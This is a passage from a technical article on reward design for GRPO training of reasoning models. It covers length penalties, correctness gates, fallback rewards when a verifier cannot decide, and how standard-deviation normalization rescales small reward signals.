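$$w < \bar a_{\text{wrong}} - \bar a_{\text{correct}}$$

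where $\bar a$ is the average auxiliary score. In words, the wrong answers must lead on the auxiliary score by more than correctness is worth.

That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the six-answer example, the correct answers average 0.51, twice the group mean, yet one of them gets a negative advantage. A correct answer gets a negative advantage exactly when it scores below the group mean. As failures become rarer, the group mean approaches the average of the correct answers, so a smaller penalty is enough to push a correct answer below the group mean. When every answer is correct, any answer with a below-average score gets a negative advantage, however large $w$ is.

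Yan and colleagues also measured the negative effect of a permanent bonus on a model that writes formal proofs. Their figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Reward | Olympiad problems solved | Tokens | Putnam problems solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 61 | 28,693 | 27 | 30,148 |
| Plus brevity and non-repetition, plain GRPO | 59 | 14,906 | 24 | 26,216 |
| Same, but the verifier sets the sign | 62 | 15,632 | 31 | 28,510 |

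In the last row, the verifier alone determines whether an advantage is positive or negative, and the auxiliary scores affect only its size. This rule applies to groups with a pass rate at or below a threshold. Above that threshold, the trainer uses the ordinary GRPO formula, so the auxiliary scores can give correct proofs negative advantages.

### Gates on rollouts and gates on groups

Designers can make a bonus conditional on correctness in two ways. A rollout-level gate gives the bonus to each correct answer, regardless of whether the group's other answers are correct. A group-level gate turns the bonus on only if enough of the group's answers are correct.

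The rollout-level gate prevents short wrong answers from earning a brevity bonus. Without it, the shortest answer in an all-fail group would get the largest advantage. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) calls a sudden, severe drop in both length and accuracy under length penalties "reward collapse", and proposes adaptive rewards that apply only to correct answers. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise gives its bonus for agreement with the other rollouts only to verified answers.

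However, this gate still rewards brevity on prompts the model barely solves. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the longer one earns 0.5 instead of 1. With mean-centring alone, the short answer gets an advantage of +0.81 and the long one +0.31. A group-level gate would give both +0.75. On a hard problem, the longer answer may use the more reliable method, and correct answers are too rare to reinforce one less because of its length.

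A correct answer of average length also gets less credit in a mixed group. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that failures, which carry no length term, lower the baseline for length. If a quarter of the answers are correct and they average 2,000 tokens, the baseline is 500 tokens, so a linear penalty treats a correct answer of 2,000 tokens as 1,500 tokens too long.

### A quota for the easiest groups

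*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) introduced GRPO-λ, which combines both gates. The trainer ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. The top 20% get the length penalty above with $\alpha = 0.2$, and the rest get plain 0/1 rewards. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a different method with the same name.

A prompt's reward therefore depends on how the model did on other prompts. In a batch of 128 groups, about 26 get the penalty. A group with 12 of 16 answers correct might be penalized in a weak batch but not in a strong one. If 40 groups are all-success, about 14 of them don't get the penalty and so provide no learning signal. The quota also penalizes the same number of groups if the model gets worse, whereas a fixed threshold would switch the penalty off as pass rates fell.

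Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems that it initially solved in two to six of eight attempts. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.90 | 100% |
| GRPO | 82.30 | 98.3% |
| Penalty in every group, before collapse | 81.94 | 55.3% |
| Penalty in every group, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.48 | 10.1% |
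| GRPO-λ | 83.42 | 52.7% |

When the length penalty was applied in every group, accuracy began to fall after 40 steps, while GRPO-λ was still stable at 100. Accuracy fell most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it dropped from 74.1% to 32.1% as answers shrank from about 15,300 tokens to 2,000, but on grade-school maths it fell by less than a point.

Negative advantages for correct answers don't easily explain why the switch helped. With 16 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if at least 15 of the 16 are correct, and GRPO-λ selects those groups first for the length penalty. The quota does limit how many such groups are penalized, and it removes the milder preference for short answers in the groups that aren't selected.

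GRPO-λ may also have just compressed the answers more slowly. At roughly equal length, its lead over the permanent penalty falls from 15 points to 1.5. A control that penalizes a random 20% of groups could test whether choosing the easiest groups matters. Dai and colleagues do report that too large a quota makes accuracy hard to maintain, and that training on overly easy problems makes reasoning length collapse quickly.

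### Shorter when all succeed, longer otherwise

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, reverse the length term instead of switching it off. They train a 1-billion-parameter model to do latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of writing its reasoning in words. A correct answer earns

$$r_i = 1 + \begin{cases} -\lambda_{\text{pen}}\, d_i & \text{if the share correct is at least } c \\ +\lambda_{\text{rew}}\, d_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d_i = \frac{\ell_i - \operatorname{mean}(\ell)}{\max(\ell) - \min(\ell)}$$

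The mean, maximum and minimum cover only correct answers, and $d_i$ is 0 if those answers all have the same length. A wrong answer earns 0, or −1 if it is malformed. In the experiments $c = 1$, so the penalty applies only when every answer is correct, and longer reasoning earns more when, for example, seven of eight are correct.

The values of $d_i$ add up to zero over the correct answers, so the length term cannot change the group's total reward. Ning and colleagues chose this centring to stop the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity. Centring prevents failures from distorting the length baseline in a mixed group, but it makes no difference in an all-success group, because GRPO subtracts the mean anyway. It also doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved, because the update follows the individual advantages and not the group's total. Ning and colleagues found that the centred penalty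 alone could still shorten reasoning and reduce accuracy, so they added the reward for longer reasoning.

| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reasoning tokens before | Reasoning tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with six reasoning steps | 49.73% | 50.11% | 8.00 | 3.76 |
| Trained with a variable number | 51.40% | 48.14% | 10.28 | 3.91 |

One model kept its accuracy and the other lost 3.3 points. No run used correctness rewards alone, so rewarding brevity may still have limited the first model's accuracy. Ordinary GRPO might have raised it.

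The coefficient for longer reasoning was 0.1 and the one for shorter reasoning was only 0.0001, yet both models shortened their reasoning on most problems and neither exceeded its earlier maximum length. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this, because it cancels the tiny coefficient in an all-success group.

### Grading the steps of a correct answer

The second stage of SCOPE-RL rewards well-organized reasoning, with brevity as only one part of the score. It starts from the model that the first stage trained on sub-questions. When an answer is correct, a language model splits it into steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical (a routine calculation), redundant, a reversion (needless doubt about a correct step) or an error. Wrong answers earn 0. With $u$, $m$, $d$, $b$ and $e$ for the shares of the five kinds of step, in that order, and $N$ for the number of steps,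 a correct answer earns

$$r = u \cdot (1 - 0.05m)(1 - 0.20d)(1 - 0.25b)(1 - 0.40e) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

A correct answer with 12 useful steps, four mechanical, two redundant, one reversion and one error earns 0.22. Deleting the two redundant steps would raise that to 0.26. The share of useful steps matters far more than the penalties. One drawback is that even a perfect solution has a low share of useful steps if the problem requires a lot of routine algebra.

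This is purely a rollout-level gate, so the grades affect mixed groups too, as HERO's reward-model scores do.

| Average over four benchmarks | Accuracy, DAPO-Math | Tokens | Accuracy, Big-Math | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.80 | 6,936 | 53.58 | 8,228 |
| SCOPE-RL, first stage | 65.86 | 6,948 | 62.36 | 6,245 |
| SCOPE-RL, both stages | 66.35 | 5,815 | 64.79 | 5,994 |

With DAPO-Math as training data, the second stage produced the whole reduction in length. With Big-Math, it shortened answers by only 4%, because the first stage had already cut them by 24%. Liu and colleagues also asked three experts to compare 200 pairs of correct answers, and the experts preferred SCOPE-RL's to GRPO's 70.5% of the time. This result reflects the combined effect of both stages.

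The ablations show that a correctness gate does not protect accuracy by itself. When Liu and colleagues removed the factor $u$, wrong answers still received no reward, but the remaining reward favoured short answers without obvious flaws. Answers shrank to 4,281 tokens and accuracy fell to 58.81%, seven points below the second stage's starting model. With $u$ but no length factor, accuracy was 63.33% and answers grew to 7,882 tokens. No run removed the gate, so the ablations do not measure its effect.

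### Solved groups and negative advantages

Because centred advantages add up to zero, a gate at full success guarantees negative advantages for some correct answers whenever their scores differ.

Rewarding shorter solutions when every rollout succeeds may do little harm on that prompt. If the model almost never fails there, making long solutions less likely mostly makes shorter correct ones more likely. But a group with no failures doesn't show that the model is this reliable, since a model that fails one attempt in ten will still often get all eight right. Training may also shorten the model's solutions to harder prompts.

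*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes what seems to be such a failure despite a group-level gate. In groups that passed the gate, a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and half of the correct ones are long, the mean reward is $0.75p$. Long correct answers then get a negative advantage when $0.75p > 0.5$, or $p > 2/3$.

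As the model improved, more of its groups passed that threshold. The report attributes the subsequent decline to negative advantages for valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. Its fix raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so in an all-success group the long answers get 0 instead of −1, while the short ones still get +1. The team added this clamp only after the affected model had finished training and did not repeat the run, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

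Other methods also avoid or limit these penalties:

- Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, rank correct answers by length and then by a ranking model's preference, and put a floor under the advantage of any correct answer.
- DRPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives every correct answer a positive weight and compares lengths only among correct answers.
- RL-ZVP reinforces every answer in an all-success group without ranking them by length or quality.

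SmartThinker, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, goes in the opposite direction from a gate at full success. It penalizes correct answers that exceed an estimated best length and recalculates the weight of that penalty for each group:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\operatorname{mean}(r^{\text{len}}) - \min(r^{\text{len}})}$$

where $r^{\text{len}}$ is zero or negative. This is the largest weight that gives no correct answer a negative advantage. In an all-success group the numerator is zero, so the penalty vanishes and the group teaches nothing. All the pressure for brevity comes from mixed groups, and it can be severe on hard prompts. If only two of eight answers are correct and one exceeds the estimated best length, that one gets an advantage of exactly zero, as though the success had never happened.

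Even so, SmartThinker raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.7% to 61.9% while cutting its token use from 9,980 to 5,169. With a fixed weight instead, the model reached 57.5% with 3,644 tokens. That run also shortened the answers more, so the sign of the advantages may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The comparison in *DRPO* has less of this problem. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.6% of its accuracy when DRPO halved its answers, but 7.1% when a standard length penalty shortened them by only 38%. Each loss is relative to the same method without a length reward.

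### Accuracy under continued pressure for brevity

Accuracy tends to fall when the pressure continues, and hard problems suffer first. ThinkPrune, an earlier method, trains a model in rounds with a lower token limit each time. Hu and colleagues tested the released models:

| Token limits | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,802 | 61.0 | 22.5 |
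| 4,000, then 3,000 | 3,679 | 59.7 | 20.0 |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 3,274 | 56.9 | 16.7 |

On the easier MATH500, the same three models scored 84.1%, 84.0% and 83.3%. Li and colleagues also found larger losses on harder benchmarks, even with DRPO. In *To Think or Not to Think*, training with a reward for short answers reduced accuracy only slightly on the easiest questions.

Training for shorter answers does not always reduce accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that multi-stage training for brevity maintained the original model's accuracy at every difficulty level of MATH-500, and that the trained model wrote longer answers for harder problems. The proof-writing model in *GDEPO* shortened its answers to olympiad problems by almost half without solving fewer of them.

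A loss of variety may also not show up in average accuracy. After its first stage, SCOPE-RL solved 14 of the 15 problems in one half of AIME 2025 at least once in 128 attempts. After the second stage it solved 12, although its accuracy on a single attempt was unchanged at 53.3%. A drop of two problems is weak evidence, but a reward that favours the tidiest correct solution could plausibly cause it by making other valid solutions less likely.

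## When the verifier cannot decide: an experiment that changes only the fallback

Most comparisons so far set a complete method against plain GRPO, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the fallback signal. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SGPO, kept the main reward fixed and varied only the fallback, training the same three models with four different ones.

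### One proof per group

JURY-RL trains on maths problems without using their known answers. For each problem:

1. The model writes eight rollouts, and the trainer finds the most common final answer. This is the majority answer, even if fewer than half the rollouts agree on it.
2. A second language model translates the problem and the majority answer into a statement in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It writes up to eight versions, and a third model picks one that matches the original problem.
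3. A fourth model tries up to 16 times to prove the statement.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, each rollout with the majority answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. If not, the fallback sets the rewards.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers this check accepted were right (its precision), and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers (its recall). A 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge had higher recall (96.1%) but lower precision (75.9%). Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the check's false acceptances come mostly from formal statements that don't match the original problem.

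At first, when every answer is new, the proofs add about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes 100. The added time falls as the trainer reuses stored results.

### A failed proof is not an all-fail group

The fallbacks in earlier sections apply when the verifier has rejected every rollout, but JURY-RL's applies when the verifier fails to prove the most common answer, which is the only one it checks. That answer may still be right, because the translation or the proof search can fail. If it is wrong, a less common answer may be right.

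Chen and colleagues tracked these cases while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The majority answer was right in 50.9% of groups at the start and 67.9% at the end, while the share of groups that needed the fallback fell from 47.0% to 29.3%. Both fallback shares are what a constant precision of 84.5% and recall of 88.0% would produce. With those rates, and the reported share of groups in which only a minority answer was right, we can estimate what the fallback groups contained:

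| Fallback groups | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No correct rollout | 74% | 60% |
| Majority answer correct but unproved | 13% | 28% |
| Only a minority answer correct | 13% | 12% |

(The estimate assumes that false proofs are equally common whether or not a minority answer is right.) Most fallback groups are therefore all-fail groups, but a growing share of them have a correct majority. By the end, a fallback that penalizes the majority answer would penalize a correct answer more than twice as often as it would have a correct minority answer to promote.

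### Four fallbacks

The simplest fallback gives every rollout zero, so the group contributes no reward gradient. The second rewards a randomly selected candidate. If the trainer picks among the distinct answers with equal probability, the reward is noise. If it picks a rollout at random and rewards every rollout with the same answer, common answers are rewarded more often, which makes this a weaker form of majority voting. Chen and colleagues do not specify which method they used. The third fallback rewards the majority answer even though its proof failed.

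The fourth, ResZero (short for residual-zero), is their own proposal. It penalizes the majority answer and ranks the other answers by how much support they have among themselves:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if } y_i \text{ gives the majority answer} \\[4pt] \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the group that gave the majority answer, $z_i$ is the share of the other minority rollouts that gave the same answer as rollout $i$, and $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$ over the minority rollouts. The constant $c$ sets the penalty on the majority and is 0.01 in the experiments. The term $c\alpha^2$ makes the eight rewards add up to zero.

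Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20, and the trainer can't prove 12. Then $\alpha = 0.5$. Each rollout that answered 15 matches two of the three other minority rollouts, so $z = 2/3$. The one that answered 20 matches none, so $z = 0$. The average $z$ over the four minority rollouts is 0.5. The rewards are −0.0025 for answering 12, +0.086 for 15 and −0.2475 for 20. Dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.10 gives advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42.

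So in this group, ResZero hardly promotes or suppresses the majority answer. It mainly promotes the runner-up and suppresses the answer that appeared only once, with no evidence about which of the three is right.

The penalty matters much more if the four minority answers all differ. Every $z_i$ is then zero, so the rewards are −0.0025 for the majority answers and +0.0025 for the others. The standard deviation is 0.0025, and dividing by it turns these tiny rewards into advantages of about −1 and +1. The table compares ResZero with the majority fallback for several vote patterns.

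| Votes for each answer | Majority fallback: majority answer | Majority fallback: other answers | ResZero: majority answer | ResZero: other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 7, 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 4, 3, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.02 | +0.84 (three), −2.42 (one) |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

When all eight rollouts agree, ResZero gives each of them $-c + c = 0$, so it provides no training signal, just like the zero reward. The other two fallbacks provide none either, because there is only one answer to reward. If one rollout disagrees with the other seven, ResZero gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone verified success gets in plain GRPO.

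Chen and colleagues also varied $c$. With $c = 0$, the number of distinct answers per problem fell sharply during training, while every positive value they tried kept it high. Accuracy was slightly lower with $c = 0.1$ than with $c = 0.01$. They describe $c = 0$ as equivalent to giving zero reward. But the formula still ranks the minority answers when some have more support than others, and removing the penalty changes almost nothing in the group with votes of 4, 3 and 1.

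### Why a majority reward reinforces itself

The majority reward is also a 0/1 mark, so Mroueh's formulas for the advantages apply, with the majority's vote share $v$ in place of the share of correct rollouts:

$$A_{\text{supporter}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissenter}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When five of eight responses agree, each of the five gets +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. When seven agree, the values are +0.38 and −2.65. GRPO therefore penalizes each dissenting response more as agreement grows. The formula sets no upper limit on this penalty, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65, and it disappears when all eight agree.

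The majority reward is dangerous because the majority may be wrong. The formulas alone don't make it dangerous, since a verifier's marks have the same effect on rare wrong answers. The update reinforces the majority answer whether or not it is correct, so a correct answer in the minority becomes rarer and the wrong answer has a larger majority in the next group.

Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse the loop in a simplified model of training on one problem in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. When the reward is agreement with other samples and the pressure to explore is weak, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it more common than a wrong majority answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that shared weights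 can make the collapse worse by driving the model toward the same answer on every problem.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives good evidence that wrong votes do less harm than this suggests. It compared the updates from majority votes and from true labels on the same responses. On all five models tested, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. A problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from other problems in the batch, and the errors from wrong votes on different problems mostly cancelled out.

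But that comparison leaves out all-fail groups, which matter most for a fallback. True labels give no update in those groups, so Wilson and colleagues measured only groups that were mixed under the true labels (164 of 256 for their main model). By the estimate above, most of JURY-RL's fallback groups are all-fail, and in those the majority reward always reinforces a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues also warn that errors may accumulate when training returns to the same problems. Their runs were short, whereas JURY-RL's training made six passes through its dataset.

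### Results with each fallback

Chen and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested on nine benchmarks, five of them in maths. The others cover programming, following instructions and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy across all nine.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
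| Proof check, zero reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof check, majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof check, ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote, no proof check | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Averaged over the three models, ResZero beat the zero reward by 1.3 points, the random answer by 5.4 and the majority answer by 6.1. Falling back on a random or majority answer was therefore worse than giving zero reward. ResZero's gain over zero reward was small, and it was smallest on the largest model, at 0.7 points.

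The majority fallback hurt accuracy mainly on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.4% on AIME 2024 and 1.7% on AIME 2025 before training to 0 on both, with 16 attempts at each of the 60 problems. On MATH-500 it scored 51.4%, compared with 75.7% with ResZero. But it still solved 90.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, about the same as with ResZero, so a team that tested only on easy problems would have missed the collapse. The smallest model showed the same pattern. The Llama model didn't collapse, and it did about as well with the majority fallback as with zero reward.

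The random fallback also hurt, scoring 4.1 points lower on average than the zero-reward fallback and leaving the Llama model slightly worse than before training. Having unequal rewards in every group is evidently not enough.

ResZero looks better when we count problems solved at least once in several attempts. On the five maths benchmarks, with 4 to 16 attempts per problem, it beat zero reward by 11.4, 4.2 and 2.7 points on the three models, in table order, and beat training on true labels on all three. This fits the design, which works against convergence on a single answer. But part of the largest gap comes from AIME 2025, where the smallest model solved nine of 30 problems with ResZero and two with zero reward. Such small benchmarks make the size of the gain uncertain.

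### Two majority runs that should have matched

The proof check should make no difference when the fallback is the majority answer, because responses that give that answer earn 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The rewards are identical to those of plain majority voting, yet the two runs differ by 4.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.4 on Llama and 7.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. Under their own formula, the result can't be evidence of this, because plain majority voting rewards the same unproved majorities. Either the code differs from the formula, or two runs with the same rewards can produce very different results. They report no repeated training runs, and their confidence intervals seem to reflect only the variation between answers sampled at test time.

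This weakens the ablation. ResZero's average advantage of 1.3 points over zero reward is smaller than the unexplained gap on two of the three models, although ResZero beat zero reward on all three. The harm from the majority fallback is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. Plain majority voting averaged only 0.8 points below zero reward, while the version with a proof check averaged 4.8 points below. It seems safe to conclude that majority rewards are risky, but the ablation doesn't show how much they typically reduce accuracy.

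A further experiment gives some support to ResZero over the majority reward. Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on the test problems, without the answers. Average accuracy was 49.8% with JURY-RL and 46.2% with majority voting. By the argument above, majority voting is the same as JURY-RL with a majority fallback. On the harder benchmarks, majority voting first improved the model and then made it worse.

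### Similar comparisons elsewhere

No other team appears to have repeated the four-way comparison, so the evidence comes from one laboratory, one training set and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Some other experiments vary part of the same design.

The closest experiment is an ablation in *NGRPO* (2025), which uses an ordinary verifier with true labels. NGRPO adds an imaginary top reward to each group, which penalizes every rollout in an all-fail group, much as in AVSPO. The ablation compared keeping the all-fail groups with dropping them, with everything else fixed. Keeping them raised a score that summarizes accuracy over different numbers of attempts from 30.5 to 31.3 on AIME 2025 and from 84.4 to 86.1 on AMC problems. These gains are close to ResZero's 1.3 points and to the 0.7 to 2.5 points that SGPO gained by using a judge in all-fail groups. *RESTRAIN* (2025) uses a similar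 shared penalty without labels. When too few rollouts agree, it sets every rollout's reward to zero and gives each one the same negative advantage.

A trainer can also respond to a failed check by checking another answer. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a grader trained on a small set of labelled problems. The grader scores the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the runner-up. If neither passes, every rollout earns zero. On 40 competition problems, this beat plain majority voting by 3.3, 5.8 and 4.8 points with three random seeds. The method changes both the check and the fallback, so we can't attribute the gain to either. The seeds still help us judge the JURY-RL ablation, because three runs of plain majority voting differed by only 1.3 points. By that standard, gaps of 4 and 7 points between runs with identical rewards would be surprising, though the tasks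 and models differ.

In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues checked the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at about 72% in each case. This may be because, by the estimate above, only about one fallback group in eight has a correct answer outside the majority, so a second proof attempt rarely finds one.

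## How normalization rescales the fallback signal

Designers often keep a fallback signal small so that a near miss counts for less than a success. GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this. In a uniform group, only the fallback scores vary, so multiplying them by a coefficient multiplies their standard deviation by the same factor, and the coefficient cancels out of the advantages.

Suppose all eight rollouts fail, and a judge gives one of them partial credit of 0.01 and the others 0. The mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033. The rollout with partial credit gets an advantage of $0.00875 / 0.0033 \approx +2.65$, and each of the others gets −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the partial credit were 0.5, or if the group had one correct answer and seven wrong ones.

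In general, if the fallback scores are $f_i$, with standard deviation $s_f$, and the coefficient is $c$, then

$$A_i = \frac{c\,(f_i - \bar f)}{c\,s_f + \epsilon} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{s_f + \epsilon/c}$$

The coefficient $c$ appears only in the term $\epsilon/c$, so it matters only if $c\,s_f$ is not much larger than $\epsilon$. The table shows the advantage of a single near miss among eight failures.

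| Partial credit | $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +2.65 | +2.57 |
| 0.0001 | +2.57 | +0.66 |
| 0.000001 | +0.66 | +0.01 |

A typical $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't stop normalization from amplifying meaninglessly small differences in score. But when a reward's coefficient is very small, the choice of $\epsilon$ can still affect the size of the advantages. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the division would restore the length reward of Ning and colleagues, which has a coefficient of 0.0001, to nearly full size. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the advantages would be at most a third of full size.

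The cancellation also affects how we should read ablations. In uniform groups, fallback coefficients of 0.01 and 0.5 produce practically the same algorithm, so a method that works equally well with both may look more robust than it is.

### A small bonus that becomes the whole reward

A permanent bonus can behave the same way. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the cancellation for a model that learns from its own majority vote. A response that disagrees with the majority earns −1, and one that agrees earns 1 plus an adjustment $\lambda b_i$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b_i$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the adjustment is at most 0.05 in either direction. $b_i$ is based on a score computed from the model's token probabilities. One version of the score favours responses in which the model was confident. Another, UID-Conj, favours responses in which uncertainty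 varies over the whole answer but changes smoothly from one part to the next.

If every response agrees with the majority, the advantage is $(b_i - \bar b)/(s_b + \epsilon/\lambda)$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the extra term is 0.00001, so $\lambda$ has practically no effect. In a group with some disagreement, write $g_i = 1$ for a response that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The centred reward is then

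$$R_i - \bar R = 2(g_i - \bar g) + \lambda\,(b_i - \bar b)$$

Here the standard deviation comes almost entirely from the votes, so it doesn't shrink along with $\lambda$, and the bonus stays small.

Suppose half of the agreeing responses have their scores adjusted by +0.05 and the other half by −0.05. If all eight responses agree, their advantages are +1 and −1. If only four agree, theirs are +1.05 and +0.95, and the four dissenters get −1.00. The same difference in score therefore has 20 times the effect in the unanimous group. The adjustment always applies, but after normalization it works much like a switched reward: it changes the advantages slightly in mixed groups and determines them entirely in unanimous ones, even when the unanimous answer is wrong.

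Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B this way for two passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2026, without the reference answers. They did not compare runs with and without the division, so they did not measure the effect of the cancellation itself. As a control, they shuffled the adjustments among the agreeing responses in each group, which kept the same set of rewards but broke their connection to particular responses.

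| Reward | AIME 2026 | MinervaMath | GPQA Diamond | CriticBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 30.67 | 25.51 | 38.59 | 66.76 |
| With shuffled UID-Conj scores | 34.00 | 26.40 | 40.10 | 67.52 |
| With real UID-Conj scores | 35.33 | 26.25 | 39.70 | 68.00 |

The shuffled scores kept more than half of the gain on every benchmark and did slightly better than the real ones on two. On AIME, the real scores led by two correct answers out of 150. These results give little evidence that the model learned anything from which responses scored well. But full-size noise did no visible harm, at least in such a short run.

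The results for Qwen3-4B are less reassuring. Majority voting alone raised its AIME accuracy from 55.3% to 60.0%. With UID-Conj it stayed at 55.3%, and with the confidence score it fell to 52.7%. A stronger model's answers should agree more often, so more of its groups would be rewarded by the bonus alone. That might explain the lower scores, though 30 problems are too few to be sure.

### Does the weight in HERO cancel?

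The weight that HERO applies to each group's rewards would cancel, even in mixed groups, if the trainer divided by the standard deviation. Tao and colleagues don't specify whether it did. In their ablation, adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on a hard-to-verify one. If they applied the weight to the rewards, as in their formula, and then divided, the two runs used practically the same algorithm and the gains were due to chance. Otherwise, they either didn't divide or applied the weight to the advantages, as the formula's heading, "advantage reweighting", suggests. Chance is hard to rule out because the hard-to-verify test seems to have only 250 problems with one answer each, so a gain of 3.8 points is nine or ten problems.

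The strength of HERO's fallback depends on whether advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the rewards of eight failures are evenly spread from −0.05 to 0.05, and the weight is 1. The best failure gets an advantage of +1.53 with the division and +0.05 without it. A lone success in a group of eight gets about +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it. The best failure's advantage is therefore more than half that of a lone success with the division, but only about a seventeenth without it.

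### The fallback's share of the batch

Dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the total size of the advantages in each group. If we ignore $\epsilon$ and use the population standard deviation, the squared advantages sum to $G$ whenever the scores differ. An all-fail group with differing fallback scores therefore has the same total as a group with real successes.

At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, 92.3% of groups are all-fail and 7.7% are mixed. If the fallback scores always differ, the fallback supplies 92% of the squared advantage on these prompts. The next table compares this with mean-centring alone, using fallback scores evenly spread over a range of 0.1, as in the HERO example.

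| Success probability p | Fallback's share, with division | Fallback's share, centred only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.6% |

Without the division, the fallback has little influence on prompts that the model occasionally solves. On prompts that it almost never solves, even a small fallback provides much of the signal, because little else contributes to it.

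A whole training set also contains easier prompts, but the fallback's share of the squared advantage can still be high. In Nie and colleagues' training run on grade-school maths, about 55% of groups were all-fail and 31% were mixed, so a fallback for the all-fail groups would have supplied about 64% of the squared advantage. Designers may therefore be training mostly on a fallback they think of as an occasional supplement.

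Squared advantage is only a rough measure of influence. It tracks the size of the update if the gradient vectors of different rollouts have about the same length and mostly unrelated directions. Gwak and Ritter point out that clipping and the KL penalty also affect the final step. Updates from different groups add up if the grader always favours the same trait, but partly cancel if its preferences are random.

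### Clustered scores and grader error

When the fallback scores in a group are nearly equal, the differences between them may be mostly grader error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model each score as the answer's true quality plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The share of the score variance that comes from error is then

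$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true quality of the failures in a group has a standard deviation of 0.2, error accounts for 6% of the variance in their scores. If the failures are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.02, error accounts for 86%. Mean-centring alone would give the second group only 7% as much squared advantage as the first, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the two groups equal weight. This is a realistic concern for all-fail groups because the answers to a problem far beyond the model's ability may all be about equally bad.

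In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting noise. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient estimated from $K$ rollouts of one prompt, $g$ its true value, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the random error in the reward, and $\text{RV}$ the total variance of the rewards for that prompt. If the trainer divides by $\sqrt{\text{RV}}$, then

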